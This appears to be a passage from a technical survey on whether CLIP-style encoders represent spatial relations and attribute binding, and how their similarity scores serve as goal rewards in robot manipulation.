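As a side effect, training on hard negatives can lead models to also give low scores to captions with a small change that leaves the meaning intact. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) found this by testing fine-tuned models on such captions, which it calls hard positives.

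This happens because every altered caption in the training set is wrong. The model can therefore lower its loss by giving a low score to anything that looks altered, without learning which alterations change the meaning. The effect also carried over between types of change. Models trained on captions with swapped words gave lower scores to captions with replaced words, whether or not the replacement changed the meaning, and models trained on replaced words did the same to captions with swapped words.

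This could make a robot's goal score depend on how the goal is worded. "Block left of bowl" and "bowl right of block" describe the same goal, but an encoder that has learned to give reordered captions low scores may score one much lower than the other. A threshold tuned on one wording would then fail on the other.

One response is to include harmless caption changes in training. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* joins two images into one and combines their captions. Reordering whole sentences keeps the combined caption true, while swapping words between the two captions makes it false. Each joined image comes with four true captions and one false one. Most reorderings in training are correct, so the encoder can't treat every reordering as an error. Hoehing and colleagues' captions have a similar safeguard, since they describe the same arrangement with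 "left" in some cases and "right" in others.

### The argument that one vector cannot be enough

Kang and colleagues argue that no training can remove the failure. In a CLIP-type space, every image and every text is a single vector of length one, and the score for a pair is the cosine between their vectors. They argue that no such space can represent which objects are present and also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, or negation.

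They consider a simplified world with *M* distinct objects and one typical image of each, where *M* is at most the number of embedding dimensions. They also assume encoders that place every vector in the best possible position. They reason that if these ideal encoders fail, real ones must fail too.

The first step concerns an image of two objects, which should be closer to each of them than to any third object. Let *o*₁, …, *o*_M be the embeddings of the single objects. Kang and colleagues choose the embedding *u* of the pair to maximise its similarity to the first two minus its similarity to all the others:

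$$u\cdot\Big(o_1+o_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}o_j\Big)=u\cdot\Big(2o_1+2o_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}o_j\Big)$$

They assume the embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, so the last sum is about zero. The best *u* for an image of two objects is then *o*₁ + *o*₂, scaled to length one.

The second step adds colours. An image of a red block should be near that of a typical block but shifted towards the word "red". If *r* and *b* are the text embeddings of "red" and "blue", δ is a small number, and *p* and *q* are the sizes of the shifts, a red block and a blue bowl together give a vector along

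$$(1-\delta)(o_{\text{block}}+o_{\text{bowl}})+p\,r+q\,b$$

A blue block and a red bowl give exactly the same sum, so the encoder cannot tell the scenes apart.

The third step, on position, uses three images of the same two objects. The first and second show them in the same part of the frame, and the first and third show them in the same left-right relation. The first image should therefore be closer than average to both of the others. Each embedding has a shared part for the objects and a small remainder for the arrangement. Kang and colleagues again choose the remainders by maximising similarity to true captions and minimising it to false ones. The remainders of the second and third images are then exactly opposite, so the first cannot be close to both.

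The weak point is the move from requirements to optima. The requirements are inequalities: one similarity must exceed another. Many arrangements of vectors can satisfy an inequality, but the proof examines only the one that maximises a particular sum. The following arrangement uses single vectors of length one and keeps both the objects and their order:

| | Block | Bowl | Cup | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
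| Photograph A and "block left of bowl" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Photograph B and "bowl left of block" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| "Block" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cup" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both photographs score 0.67 with "block" and 0 with "cup", so the embeddings represent the objects correctly. Each photograph scores 1 with its own caption and 0.78 with the swapped one. With more objects, a separate coordinate for each object's side distinguishes the correct caption from the swapped one for every pair.

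The colour step has a similar gap because it assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction. If a red block also had a component that a red bowl lacked, the two sums would differ. Kang and colleagues simulated random deviations and found that the cosine between the two scenes stayed at approximately 1, but they required only that it be below 1.

The argument establishes only that an encoder that represents a scene as a plain sum of object vectors and attribute vectors cannot record which attribute goes with which object, and that no new way of comparing the pooled vectors can recover that information. The encoders of Yamamoto and colleagues are an exception to the broader claim, since they learned left and right with one vector per image and cosine similarity.

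Real encoders also depart from the assumptions. If object embeddings summed to about zero, the average cosine between random nouns would be near zero. Hoehing and colleagues measured 0.79 for CLIP's text embeddings, so the average of many noun embeddings has a length of about 0.89. With such vectors, the optimum in the first step would point away from the average of all objects and would no longer be the sum of the two in the picture. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) found that, before scaling to length one, image and text embeddings form two separate shells, both shifted away from the origin. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes an uneven space with several dense regions. The conclusion about colours is also too strong for CLIP, because when an image contains only two objects, probes can usually recover each object's attributes from the image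 embedding.

Still, CLIP behaves somewhat like a sum. Kang and colleagues found that the more objects a COCO photograph contains, the lower its similarity to the name of each one. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity was no higher than for images of random noise. A sum of fixed length would show a similar drop, because each added object would leave a smaller share for the rest. The drop is a concern for a robot working on a cluttered table.

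### A score from patches and words

Kang and colleagues propose an alternative that skips pooling. They keep CLIP's weights frozen and compute the cosine between every word vector and every patch feature. This gives a grid of 30 by 197 numbers, with 196 columns for patches and one for the image's summary vector. The position of a column shows where its patch lies in the image, and the order of the rows follows the order of the words. A small convolutional network then looks for local patterns in the grid and outputs one score.

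The rows for words such as "left of" contained little useful information, as these words don't correspond to anything visible. Kang and colleagues replaced each of these rows with a fixed random pattern, one per relation, so that the network could tell which relation was meant. They trained the network on about 20,000 examples, each with a matching image and caption, a hard negative image and a hard negative caption. The table compares the trained network with ordinary encoders on tests of position.

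| Scorer | What'sUp (chance 25%) | COCO positions (chance 50%) | Visual Genome positions (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 30.5% | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| SigLIP | 26.0% | 47.4% | 51.1% |
| Grid scorer, trained on computer-made scenes | 62.6% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Grid scorer, trained on COCO | 63.7% | 72.4% | 67.0% |

These gains are much larger than those from NegCLIP or MACCO on comparable tests, but the scores are still well below human scores. Without the fixed patterns, the scorer trained on computer-made scenes fell from 62.6% to 48.6% on What'sUp. Fine-tuning CLIP itself on the same scenes gave 25.5%, and a small network given only the two pooled embeddings gave 25.4%. Kang and colleagues take these two failures as support for their proof. But Hoehing and colleagues got a small gain from fine-tuning on similar material, so the failures may be partly due to how the models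 were trained.

The grid scorer loses some of CLIP's convenience. Accuracy on a flower-naming test fell from 67.7% to 43.7% with the COCO version. The scorer also needs a list of relation words. Extending the list with a language model helped only slightly on longer captions. That version scored 63.8% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects, compared with 59.8% for the fixed list and 60.2% for plain CLIP. The grid records only positions in a flat picture, so Kang and colleagues gave "above" and "behind" the same pattern. A robot told to hold a block above a bowl would get the same goal as one told to put it down behind the bowl.

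## Is the relation absent from the embedding or only unread by the score?

A similarity score at chance level can mean that pooling has removed the information about which object is where, or that the embedding still contains it but comparison with a caption doesn't recover it. Which explanation is correct is the main point of dispute about these encoders. A robot needs another encoder, or at least access to the patch features, if the information is gone, whereas a new way of comparing the same vectors would be enough if it is still there. The answer depends on the scene. The embedding usually contains information about colours and the position of a single moving object, but when two objects trade places, pooling seems to lose the information about which is where.

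### Which colour belongs to which object

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh tested the two explanations using colours. They used computer-generated images of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and had CLIP ViT-L/14 choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 58% of the time for simple shapes and 50% for coloured animals. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

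They then trained probes on the frozen embeddings, one for each kind of object. The cube probe, for example, had to pick the cube's colour from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No combination of two coloured objects appeared in both the training and the test pictures. The probes were right 96% of the time for shapes and 95% for animals from image embeddings, and 100% for both from text embeddings.

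As a control, the researchers trained new encoders only to report which colours a scene contained. Probes on these embeddings reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text. From the two colours alone, a probe could reach about 56%, because a random choice between them would be right half the time when the objects differed in colour and always when they matched. The control encoders therefore kept some link between colours and objects, although their training did not require it, but the link in CLIP's embeddings was much more reliable.

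In another test, a probe had to detect whether a picture of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A list of the picture's colours and shapes is the same either way. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while choosing between captions describing the two cases was no better than chance.

### A linear correction

The image and text embeddings may both contain the pairing of colours and objects but represent it along different directions. The probes' weights support this idea. For shapes, the cosine between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was only 0.20. To line the directions up, Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied each text embedding by a learned matrix *A* before comparing it with the image:

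$$\text{score}=u\cdot(Av)$$

The method, called LABCLIP, keeps the encoders frozen and trains only *A*, using swapped captions as hard negatives, as NegCLIP does. For CLIP ViT-L/14, *A* has about 590,000 entries, while the model has 428 million weights. *A* changes the difference between two caption embeddings from *v* − *v′* to *A*(*v* − *v′*), so caption embeddings can point in directions that the text encoder does not produce by itself.

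| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes with swapped colours (chance 50%) | 58% | 95% | – |
| Animals with swapped colours (chance 50%) | 50% | 94% | – |
| ARO, relations (chance 50%) | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes (chance 50%) | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words (chance 50%) | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| ImageNet, classified by caption | 56% | 46% | 53% |

The first two rows use the larger ViT-L/14 model, and the others use ViT-B/32. On shapes, the correction also raised the cosine similarity between the two sets of probe weights to 0.75.

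The first two rows are the best evidence that the information was already in the image embedding. A fixed matrix cannot add information to an embedding, and neither caption in these tests sounds more natural than the other. The gains on ARO are weaker evidence, because a model can pass much of that test without the picture. The correction also lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 10 points.

Learning to match colours did not help with position. On the What'sUp photographs, LABCLIP stayed at 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained the matrix on half of these photographs, using captions with the wrong position as hard negatives, and accuracy on the other half rose to 54%. A linear correction can therefore recover some information about position. The average does not show whether left and right improved, because better results on "on" and "under" could account for all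 of the gain.

### Combinations missing from training

An earlier study, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* by Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), concluded that CLIP's image embeddings behave like a "bag of concepts". The study used similar scenes, but each caption named only one object. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the five choices would be "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random descriptions. On the study's main test set, CLIP was right 92% of the time when the picture contained one object and 31% when it contained two. An encoder that detected colours and shapes but not which colour belonged to which shape would choose at random among the first three captions and be right 33% of the time.

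Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy to 87% on the colour-shape pairs in the training set, but it scored 0.25% on new ones. Koishigarina and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies largely to whether the tested pairs had appeared in training. Lewis and colleagues kept some pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training. In the later study, brown cubes appeared in training, though not beside every other object. LABCLIP scored only 1.3% on the earlier study's split, but 94.3% when the researchers reshuffled the same data so that every colour-shape pair appeared in training. LABCLIP's correction seems to learn where each familiar combination lies in the embedding space, not a general rule for combining colours and shapes.

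*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) offers an explanation based on a vector for each coloured object, estimated by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. The sum of two such vectors closely approximates the embedding of a scene with both objects. Averaging separately for each place an object can take in the scene gave sums that accounted for 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings of animals and 92% in its text embeddings. The vector for a red cube also contains something beyond the vectors for "red" and "cube", which lets a probe find the right pairing.

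Uselis and colleagues then trained a small network to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes. With enough training data, the predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes even for new combinations, but for image encoders the right combinations could be identified from them less than 20% of the time. CLIP's vector for a red cube is apparently hard to work out from its vectors for other red objects and other cubes. If each encoder has its own unpredictable vector for every combination, there is little reason to expect the image and text vectors for the same combination to align. This evidence is indirect, because a different kind of predictor might still find a simple rule, though two tree-based methods gave similar results.

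Contrastive encoders can learn a general rule when the training data covers enough combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on scenes written as lists of symbols. With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to recognise the rest reliably. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%.

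The embeddings of the successful models fit a formula that both multiplies and adds features. A simplified example with one number per feature shows why multiplication helps. Let red be 2, blue 1, cube 3 and sphere 1. Adding all the numbers gives 7 both for a red cube and a blue sphere and for a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying within each object before adding gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for the first scene and 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for the second. These models are another exception to Kang and colleagues' claim that a single vector per scene cannot represent such pairings.

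### A photograph and its mirror image

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou investigated left and right in ten encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. Their main test uses the 206 What'sUp photographs in which an object is left or right of a table or chair. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right and changes little else. If *u* is the embedding of a photograph and *u*ₘ that of its mirror image, the embedding splits into two parts:

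$$u^{+}=\frac{u+u_m}{2},\qquad u^{-}=\frac{u-u_m}{2}$$

Mirroring the photograph leaves *u*⁺ unchanged and reverses the sign of *u*⁻. For any list of weights *w*,

$$w\cdot u-w\cdot u_m=2\,w\cdot u^{-}$$

so a probe or caption can score the photograph and its mirror image differently only through *u*⁻. This part is small. Its length is about 0.05 in an embedding of length one, which puts a photograph and its mirror image only about 6 degrees apart.

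Probes trained on *u*⁻ distinguished left from right for pairs of objects absent from training, with 77% to 99% accuracy depending on the encoder. Probes trained on the whole embedding scored 65% to 94%, so removing the part that mirroring leaves unchanged made the relation easier to detect.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou kept the caption fixed, as in goal scoring, and compared each photograph with its mirror image. They repeated each test with the opposite caption, because an encoder may rank unmirrored photographs higher whatever the caption. One encoder ranked the original photograph higher 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% of the time with the opposite one. After correction for this bias, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%, consistent with chance. When they compared two real photographs of the same objects in opposite arrangements, the average was 50.2%.

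The probes succeed on these photographs where the caption scores fail, so the embedding holds useful information that the score does not use. But the photographs do not test whether the embedding records the relation between the two objects. Using an object detector, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that the table or chair stays near the centre of both photographs in a pair and only the smaller object moves. The smaller object's side of the frame gives the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs they checked. The probe could therefore succeed even if the embedding records only where the mug is, without relating it to the table. Similarly, when a robot moves a block around a fixed bowl under a fixed camera, the block's position in the frame could be enough to determine where it is relative to the bowl.

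### A search through a million captions

Better wording might make the score depend on left and right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou first tried 22 pairs of ordinary phrasings. For each encoder, they chose the best pair on some photographs and tested it on others, where it scored between 48% and 56%.

To test whether the text embeddings span the needed direction, the researchers took the 128 dimensions that contain about 85% of the variation in the embeddings of 20,000 COCO captions. The best single direction in that space separated left from right with 69% to 97% accuracy. Combinations of caption embeddings can therefore capture the distinction, but ordinary captions about left and right do not. The difference between their embeddings was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates left from right in image embeddings, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.08 in every encoder. Captions may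 miss the image directions for counts in the same way.

Finally, the researchers built a million captions from templates and searched them for each encoder. They chose the best pair of captions on half of the object pairs and tested it on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with medians of 49% to 56%. The exception was ConvNeXt-CLIP, a convolutional encoder, with a median of 67.8% over 20 splits. In one search, its winning caption began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket", which nobody would write as an instruction. A caption outside the million might still work for the other nine encoders.

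### Predicting accuracy from alignment and scatter

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also predict how well a pair of captions will do from the geometry of the embeddings. Let Δ be the average embedding of the "left" photographs minus that of the "right" ones, and let δ be the difference between the two caption embeddings. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how individual photographs scatter around their group's average. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same scatter, and the boundary lies halfway between them, the expected accuracy is

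$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta}{2\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The numerator is large when the caption difference lines up with the difference between the groups. The square root measures the scatter along the direction of the caption difference. If the group averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart along that direction, accuracy is Φ(0.05), or 52%. If they are two standard deviations apart, it is Φ(1), or 84%.

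The predictions were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points for "left" and "right" and 2.2 points for "on" and "under". The result for "on" and "under" is the better test of the formula, because all the encoders were near 50% on "left" and "right", where predicting 50% every time would also have worked well. For "on" and "under", the encoders' accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 72.8%, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.95.

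With the best possible direction in place of the caption difference, the formula gives 93.5% for left and right. It also accounts for the exceptional caption in ConvNeXt-CLIP. For that caption pair, the cosine between δ and Δ was 0.128, and the formula predicted 61.5%; the pair scored 63.5%. For an ordinary phrasing, the cosine was 0.023 and the formula predicted 51.5%.

### When two objects trade places

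To test whether an embedding records which object is on which side, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made 300 sets of four images that differ only in the objects' positions. For each set, they cut two objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them on a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright. A dog might appear right of a chair, then below it, left of it and above it. The dog and the chair swap places between the first and third images.

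| Test | Range over ten encoders | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical arrangement, from the embedding | 99.8–100% | 50% |
| Which object is on which side, from the embedding | 46–59% | 50% |
| All four arrangements, probe on the embedding | 48–51% | 25% |
| All four arrangements, ordinary captions | 25–31% | 25% |
| All four arrangements, from patch features | 81–99% | 25% |

The probes on the embedding scored almost exactly 50% on the four arrangements. A probe would score 50% if it could detect whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but had to guess their order. The patch features of the same images still contain the order, so pooling loses it.

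A linear probe can miss information that an embedding represents in a more complicated form. The researchers therefore tried three kinds of nonlinear classifier, in 80 combinations of encoder, classifier and input. Only one exceeded 60% accuracy, at 61.3%. The same classifiers detected an artificial signal of similar strength almost perfectly, so a shortage of training images does not explain the result. Using photographic backgrounds did not improve accuracy.

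Pooled embeddings also did poorly on cluttered real photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested 1,224 statements about left and right from Visual Spatial Reasoning, a collection based on COCO photographs. Probes on the embedding scored 48% to 53%, no better than guessing without the picture. On a subset with frequent pairs of objects, a method using patch features scored 72% to 75%.

Pooling therefore seems to preserve the pairing of colours with objects better than the pairing of places with objects.

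### Weighting patches by position

Since the patch features contain the answer in both cases, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use them to repair the score. Give each of the *N* patches a horizontal position *x*ⱼ, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let *p*ⱼ be its feature. For every image, they store a second vector,

$$X=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j$$

scaled to length one. Comparing *X* with the text embedding of "block" gives an average in which patches on the left count negatively and patches on the right count positively. A good match on the left therefore lowers the result. Suppose an image is a single row of four patches, with a block in the first and a bowl in the last. Leaving out the scaling, the sums are:

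| Position of patch | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Plain average | Position-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with "block" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Match with "bowl" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For "block left of bowl", the method subtracts the block's weighted average from the bowl's, which gives 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. For "bowl left of block", it gives −0.10. If the block and bowl swap places, both results change sign, but the plain averages stay at 0.15.

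The repaired score adds this result to the ordinary one:

$$\text{score}=\cos(u,v)+\beta\,X\cdot(v_{\text{bowl}}-v_{\text{block}})$$

A second stored vector does the same for above and below. The method sets the weight β from the spread of scores on unlabelled images and has no trained parameters. The relation word only selects an axis and a sign, so it does not matter that text pooling loses much of that word. A query that names no relation gets its ordinary score.

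The patch features must be comparable with text embeddings, which takes some care. Applying CLIP's last layers to each patch separately gave 13% on left and right in What'sUp, far worse than guessing. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead split the result of the encoder's own pooling step into one vector per patch. Let *h*ⱼ be a patch feature before pooling, μ the weighted average that pooling computes, *g* the layers that follow and *J* the matrix of derivatives of *g* at μ. Then

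$$p_j=g(\mu)+J\,(h_j-\mu)$$

Averaging these *p*ⱼ with the encoder's own pooling weights gives exactly the ordinary embedding *g*(μ), because the weighted differences *h*ⱼ − μ sum to zero. The same CLIP model reached 77% with these features.

Training a new pooling step worked less well. The researchers trained small attention networks on 47,000 pasted images. The networks scored 98% to 100% on new images of the same kind, but 29 of the 30 versions scored only 45% to 59% on the What'sUp photographs. A probe trained in simulation may similarly fail on images from a real camera.

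### Gains and costs

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested the repair by searching 118,287 COCO photographs with 6,595 left/right queries. They compared each correct photograph with others containing the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. Depending on the encoder, the ordinary score ranked the correct photograph higher 51% to 53% of the time, and the repaired score did so 81% to 96% of the time. When the correct photograph was ranked against 20 reversed ones, it came first about 5% of the time with the ordinary score, which is chance level, and 37% to 75% of the time with the repaired score. For above/below queries, accuracy in single comparisons rose from 50–53% to 78–93%.

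This test suits the repair, because its labels come from the centres of objects and the repair also estimates where objects are on average. An ordinary object detector did about as well. The detector and the repair with the best encoder both scored 99.0% on left and right in What'sUp. On the cluttered photographs, the detector scored 77.5% and the repair 76.3%. The repair's main advantage is that a search engine can store its vectors in advance, while the detector takes roughly a quarter of a second per image. Storing vectors in advance matters less for a robot, which scores one new camera image at a time.

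The repair triples the storage needed per image, or doubles it with compression. It also requires each query to be split into an object, a relation and another object. With freely worded queries, a simple parser found these parts in only 37% of the left/right cases, and average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. A person could split a robot's instruction by hand, but each name must still refer to only one object. If there are several blocks on the table, the method averages their positions. In photographs with such ambiguities, accuracy was about 4 points lower.

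The repair made ordinary searches worse. Among COCO captions in which the parser found a relation, the share that ranked the right photograph first fell from 29–53% to 19–30%. In a search through thousands of unrelated pictures, the position term can outweigh the evidence about which objects are present. Over all captions, the share fell by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, because the parser found a relation in few of them.

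### Training on captions that state the relation

If the image embedding already encodes which side a moving object is on, training on better captions might align the text encoder with that information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 photographs, varying the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation from none to all. Each model processed about 29 million image-caption pairs, counting repeats.

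The 24 models averaged 50.0% on left versus right in What'sUp, and the share of training captions that stated a relation made no visible difference. Even when every training caption stated a relation, the embeddings of the "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees. Probe accuracy on the image embeddings rose slightly, from 66–73% with no relational captions to 75% when all captions were relational. Training on relational captions thus seems to have added a little information about position to the image embeddings without aligning the text embeddings with it.

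Further experiments put each photograph's mirror image in the same batch, with "left" and "right" swapped in the caption. Three models trained this way scored 47% to 53%, compared with 40% to 49% for three trained on the same pairs in separate batches. These models had only 65,536 different training pairs. Three fine-tuned versions of an existing CLIP model scored 48.5% to 51.5%. One of them had learned its computer-generated training scenes almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to photographs.

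Hoehing and colleagues raised left/right accuracy to 56–57% with similar fine-tuning, and Yamamoto and colleagues trained small encoders that learned left and right well. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou see no contradiction with their own results, because the models, data and tests differ. Hoehing and colleagues had the encoder choose between captions for one photograph, while Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared photographs for one caption. Yamamoto and colleagues' encoders processed rows of numbered pixels. With only 206 photographs, a gain of 6 or 7 points would be hard to detect in a single model. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou would probably have noticed such a gain across the 24 models trained from scratch, but their results do not rule out success with far more data or a different loss.

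The mirror and rotation tests apply only to left, right, above and below in the image plane. Neither turns "in front of" into "behind", so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave open whether pooling loses depth relations or the embedding keeps them but comparison with a caption does not detect them. "Left" always means the viewer's left. The repair does not use the viewpoint information needed for an instruction to put a block to the left of a bowl as seen by someone across the table.

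## The argument for similarity as a goal score in manipulation

Defenders of similarity scores can accept that CLIP confuses left and right, because many robot tasks do not depend on that distinction. A robot told to open a microwave, for example, has to produce one large, visible change. If the camera is fixed, the walls, the counter and most of the objects look the same in every frame, so subtracting a baseline should remove most of their effect on the score. Sonthalia and colleagues found consistent directions within one kind of image, which gives this idea some support because frames of a single kitchen are all one kind of image.

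### Comparing changes instead of states

Cui and colleagues built this idea into a framework called ZeST (zero-shot task specification). A user supplies a picture of the goal, *o*\*, and a picture from before the change, *o*\*₀, such as an open microwave and a closed one. The robot supplies its current camera image, *o*ₜ, and an image of the starting state, *o*₀. The score is the cosine between the two changes, or delta features:

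$$\text{score}=\cos\big(f(o_t)-f(o_0),\;f(o^{*})-f(o^{*}_0)\big)$$

Subtracting one embedding from the other in each pair of pictures removes what the two pictures have in common, so the microwave in the user's pictures can be in a different kitchen from the robot's. When the goal is given in words, text embeddings replace those of the user's two pictures.

Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding responds to the microwave door and another to the robot's arm, and that the user's two pictures differ by (0.3, 0). When the door is a third of the way open, the robot's image has changed by (0.1, 0.1), which scores 0.71. When the door is fully open and the arm is in the same place, the change is (0.3, 0.1), which scores 0.95. The score rises because the door now accounts for a larger share of the change. But if the arm were out of view both times, the changes would be (0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0),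 and both would score 1 because the cosine ignores the size of a change. The score would then show that the door was opening, but not how far it had opened.

Cui and colleagues tested the score on recordings from a simulated kitchen. They added random noise to the actions of trained controllers so that some attempts succeeded and others failed. They then used CLIP to rank the frames from attempts at one task and counted how many of the top 25 met the goal.

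| Task | Random frames | Picture from the same kitchen | Internet pictures | Drawings | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner knob 2 | 4.9% | 100.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Burner knob 3 | 10.9% | 98.0% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Left hinged door | 5.7% | 91.0% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Right hinged door | 5.3% | 100.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Sliding door | 33.4% | 62.0% | 80.3% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
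| Microwave | 8.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| Average | 11.4% | 90.8% | 60.7% | 41.9% | 9.8% |

Goal pictures worked well, but sentences did slightly worse than random selection, averaging 9.8% across the six tasks. Most of that average comes from the right hinged door. On the other five tasks, sentences averaged 2.6%, while random selection would average 12.6%.

The burner knob results show that the choice of goal picture also matters. With a goal picture from the same kitchen, CLIP found the turned knobs almost perfectly, so its image embeddings do change when a knob turns. With internet pictures, it did only a little better than random selection, probably because turning the knob on a different cooker moves the embedding in a different direction. A picture from the same kitchen avoids this problem, but taking one usually requires somebody to do the task first.

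A harder test mixed the recordings of all the tasks, so CLIP also had to find the right object. Its average fell to 77.3% with pictures from the same kitchen, 37.0% with internet pictures and 0% with sentences. The 37.0% is still nearly 14 times the rate for random selection. Two encoders trained only on images, ResNet50 and MoCo, scored 1% and 0% with internet pictures.

### Training on the scores, and real videos

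Cui and colleagues also used the score as a reward in offline reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying new actions. With internet pictures as goals, the trained controller reached 90.77% of an expert's return. Plain imitation of the same recordings reached 80.67%, and the recorded attempts averaged 81.19%. The score evidently helped the learner favour the better attempts.

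This is an easier test than learning by trial and error. The recordings came from fairly competent controllers, and a robot that learns only from recordings has little chance to find odd states that score highly without meeting the goal. The 90.77% figure also applies to goal pictures that the researchers selected for high similarity. In another experiment, they ranked whole attempts by score, trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train new controllers. The new controllers did better than imitation on two of five tasks.

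The method did less well on real videos. Cui and colleagues used short clips of people opening things such as doors, drawers and laptops, taken from Something-Something-V2, a collection of everyday actions filmed with hand-held cameras. When all the clips showed the same kind of object, 47.1% of CLIP's top frames met the goal, which the researchers describe as only marginally better than random guessing. ResNet50 and MoCo both scored about 90%. With mixed objects, CLIP scored 6.0%, ResNet50 49.1% and MoCo 54.7%. So the change was visible in the frames and delta features could detect it, but CLIP's embeddings were poorly suited to the task. Neither ResNet50 nor MoCo has a text encoder, so with either one, goals could no longer be given in words.

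CLIP did much better in a related test on the same kind of video, in which it had to find a matching action. This test used each frame's change from the first frame of its clip, and 74% of CLIP's top choices were correct. Part of the improvement may come from a looser criterion, since the same action on a different object could count as correct. But taking the baseline from the same clip also removes differences between rooms and camera positions, and a robot with a fixed camera always has such a baseline.

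### Projecting onto the line between two sentences

Rocamonde and colleagues take their baseline from a second sentence instead of a picture. To make a simulated humanoid kneel, they pair the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling" with the baseline "a humanoid robot". The embeddings of the two sentences, *v* for the goal and *b* for the baseline, are two points, and a line runs through them. The method moves the image embedding *u* part or all of the way to the nearest point on that line, then measures how far the result is from the goal:

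$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}(u)+(1-\alpha)\,u-v\big\|^2$$

Here proj(*u*) is the nearest point on the line, all three embeddings have length one, and α sets the strength of the projection. Let *D* be the distance between the two sentence embeddings and ρ the distance from *u* to the line. Let *t* be the position of proj(*u*) along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the goal. The two distances are at right angles, so the reward becomes

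$$R=1-\tfrac12\Big[(1-t)^2D^2+(1-\alpha)^2\rho^2\Big]$$

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine. With α = 1, the distance from the line no longer matters, and the reward depends only on *t*, which equals

$$t=\frac12+\frac{u\cdot v-u\cdot b}{D^2}$$

Full projection therefore scores an image by how much better it matches the goal sentence than the baseline sentence. Suppose the two sentences have a cosine of 0.9, so that *D*² is 0.2. One frame has a cosine of 0.29 with the goal and 0.25 with the baseline, which gives *t* = 0.7. Another has cosines of 0.26 and 0.20, which gives *t* = 0.8. The second frame ranks higher under projection despite its lower cosine with the goal, because part of the first frame's cosine only reflects how well it matches "a humanoid robot". However, projection cannot help if the difference between the sentences does not align with the change in the images, as happens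 with "left" and "right".

With CLIP's score as its only reward, the humanoid learned five of the eight poses that Rocamonde and colleagues tried: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts at each pose, counting an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at those five poses, in 64% of attempts at "hands on hips", and in no attempts at "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg".

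These results show that a sentence can be enough to train a simulated body, but they come from training with the plain cosine (α = 0). In a separate test on kneeling, the projection made the scores agree better with human labels, mainly for smaller encoders. It did not help with the three poses that had failed, and stronger projection made the results on those poses worse.

Rocamonde and colleagues generally attribute their failures to known weaknesses of such encoders, including limited spatial reasoning and trouble with unrealistic images. For "hands on hips" and "arms crossed", they suggest that CLIP cannot detect the small difference between these poses and ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet.

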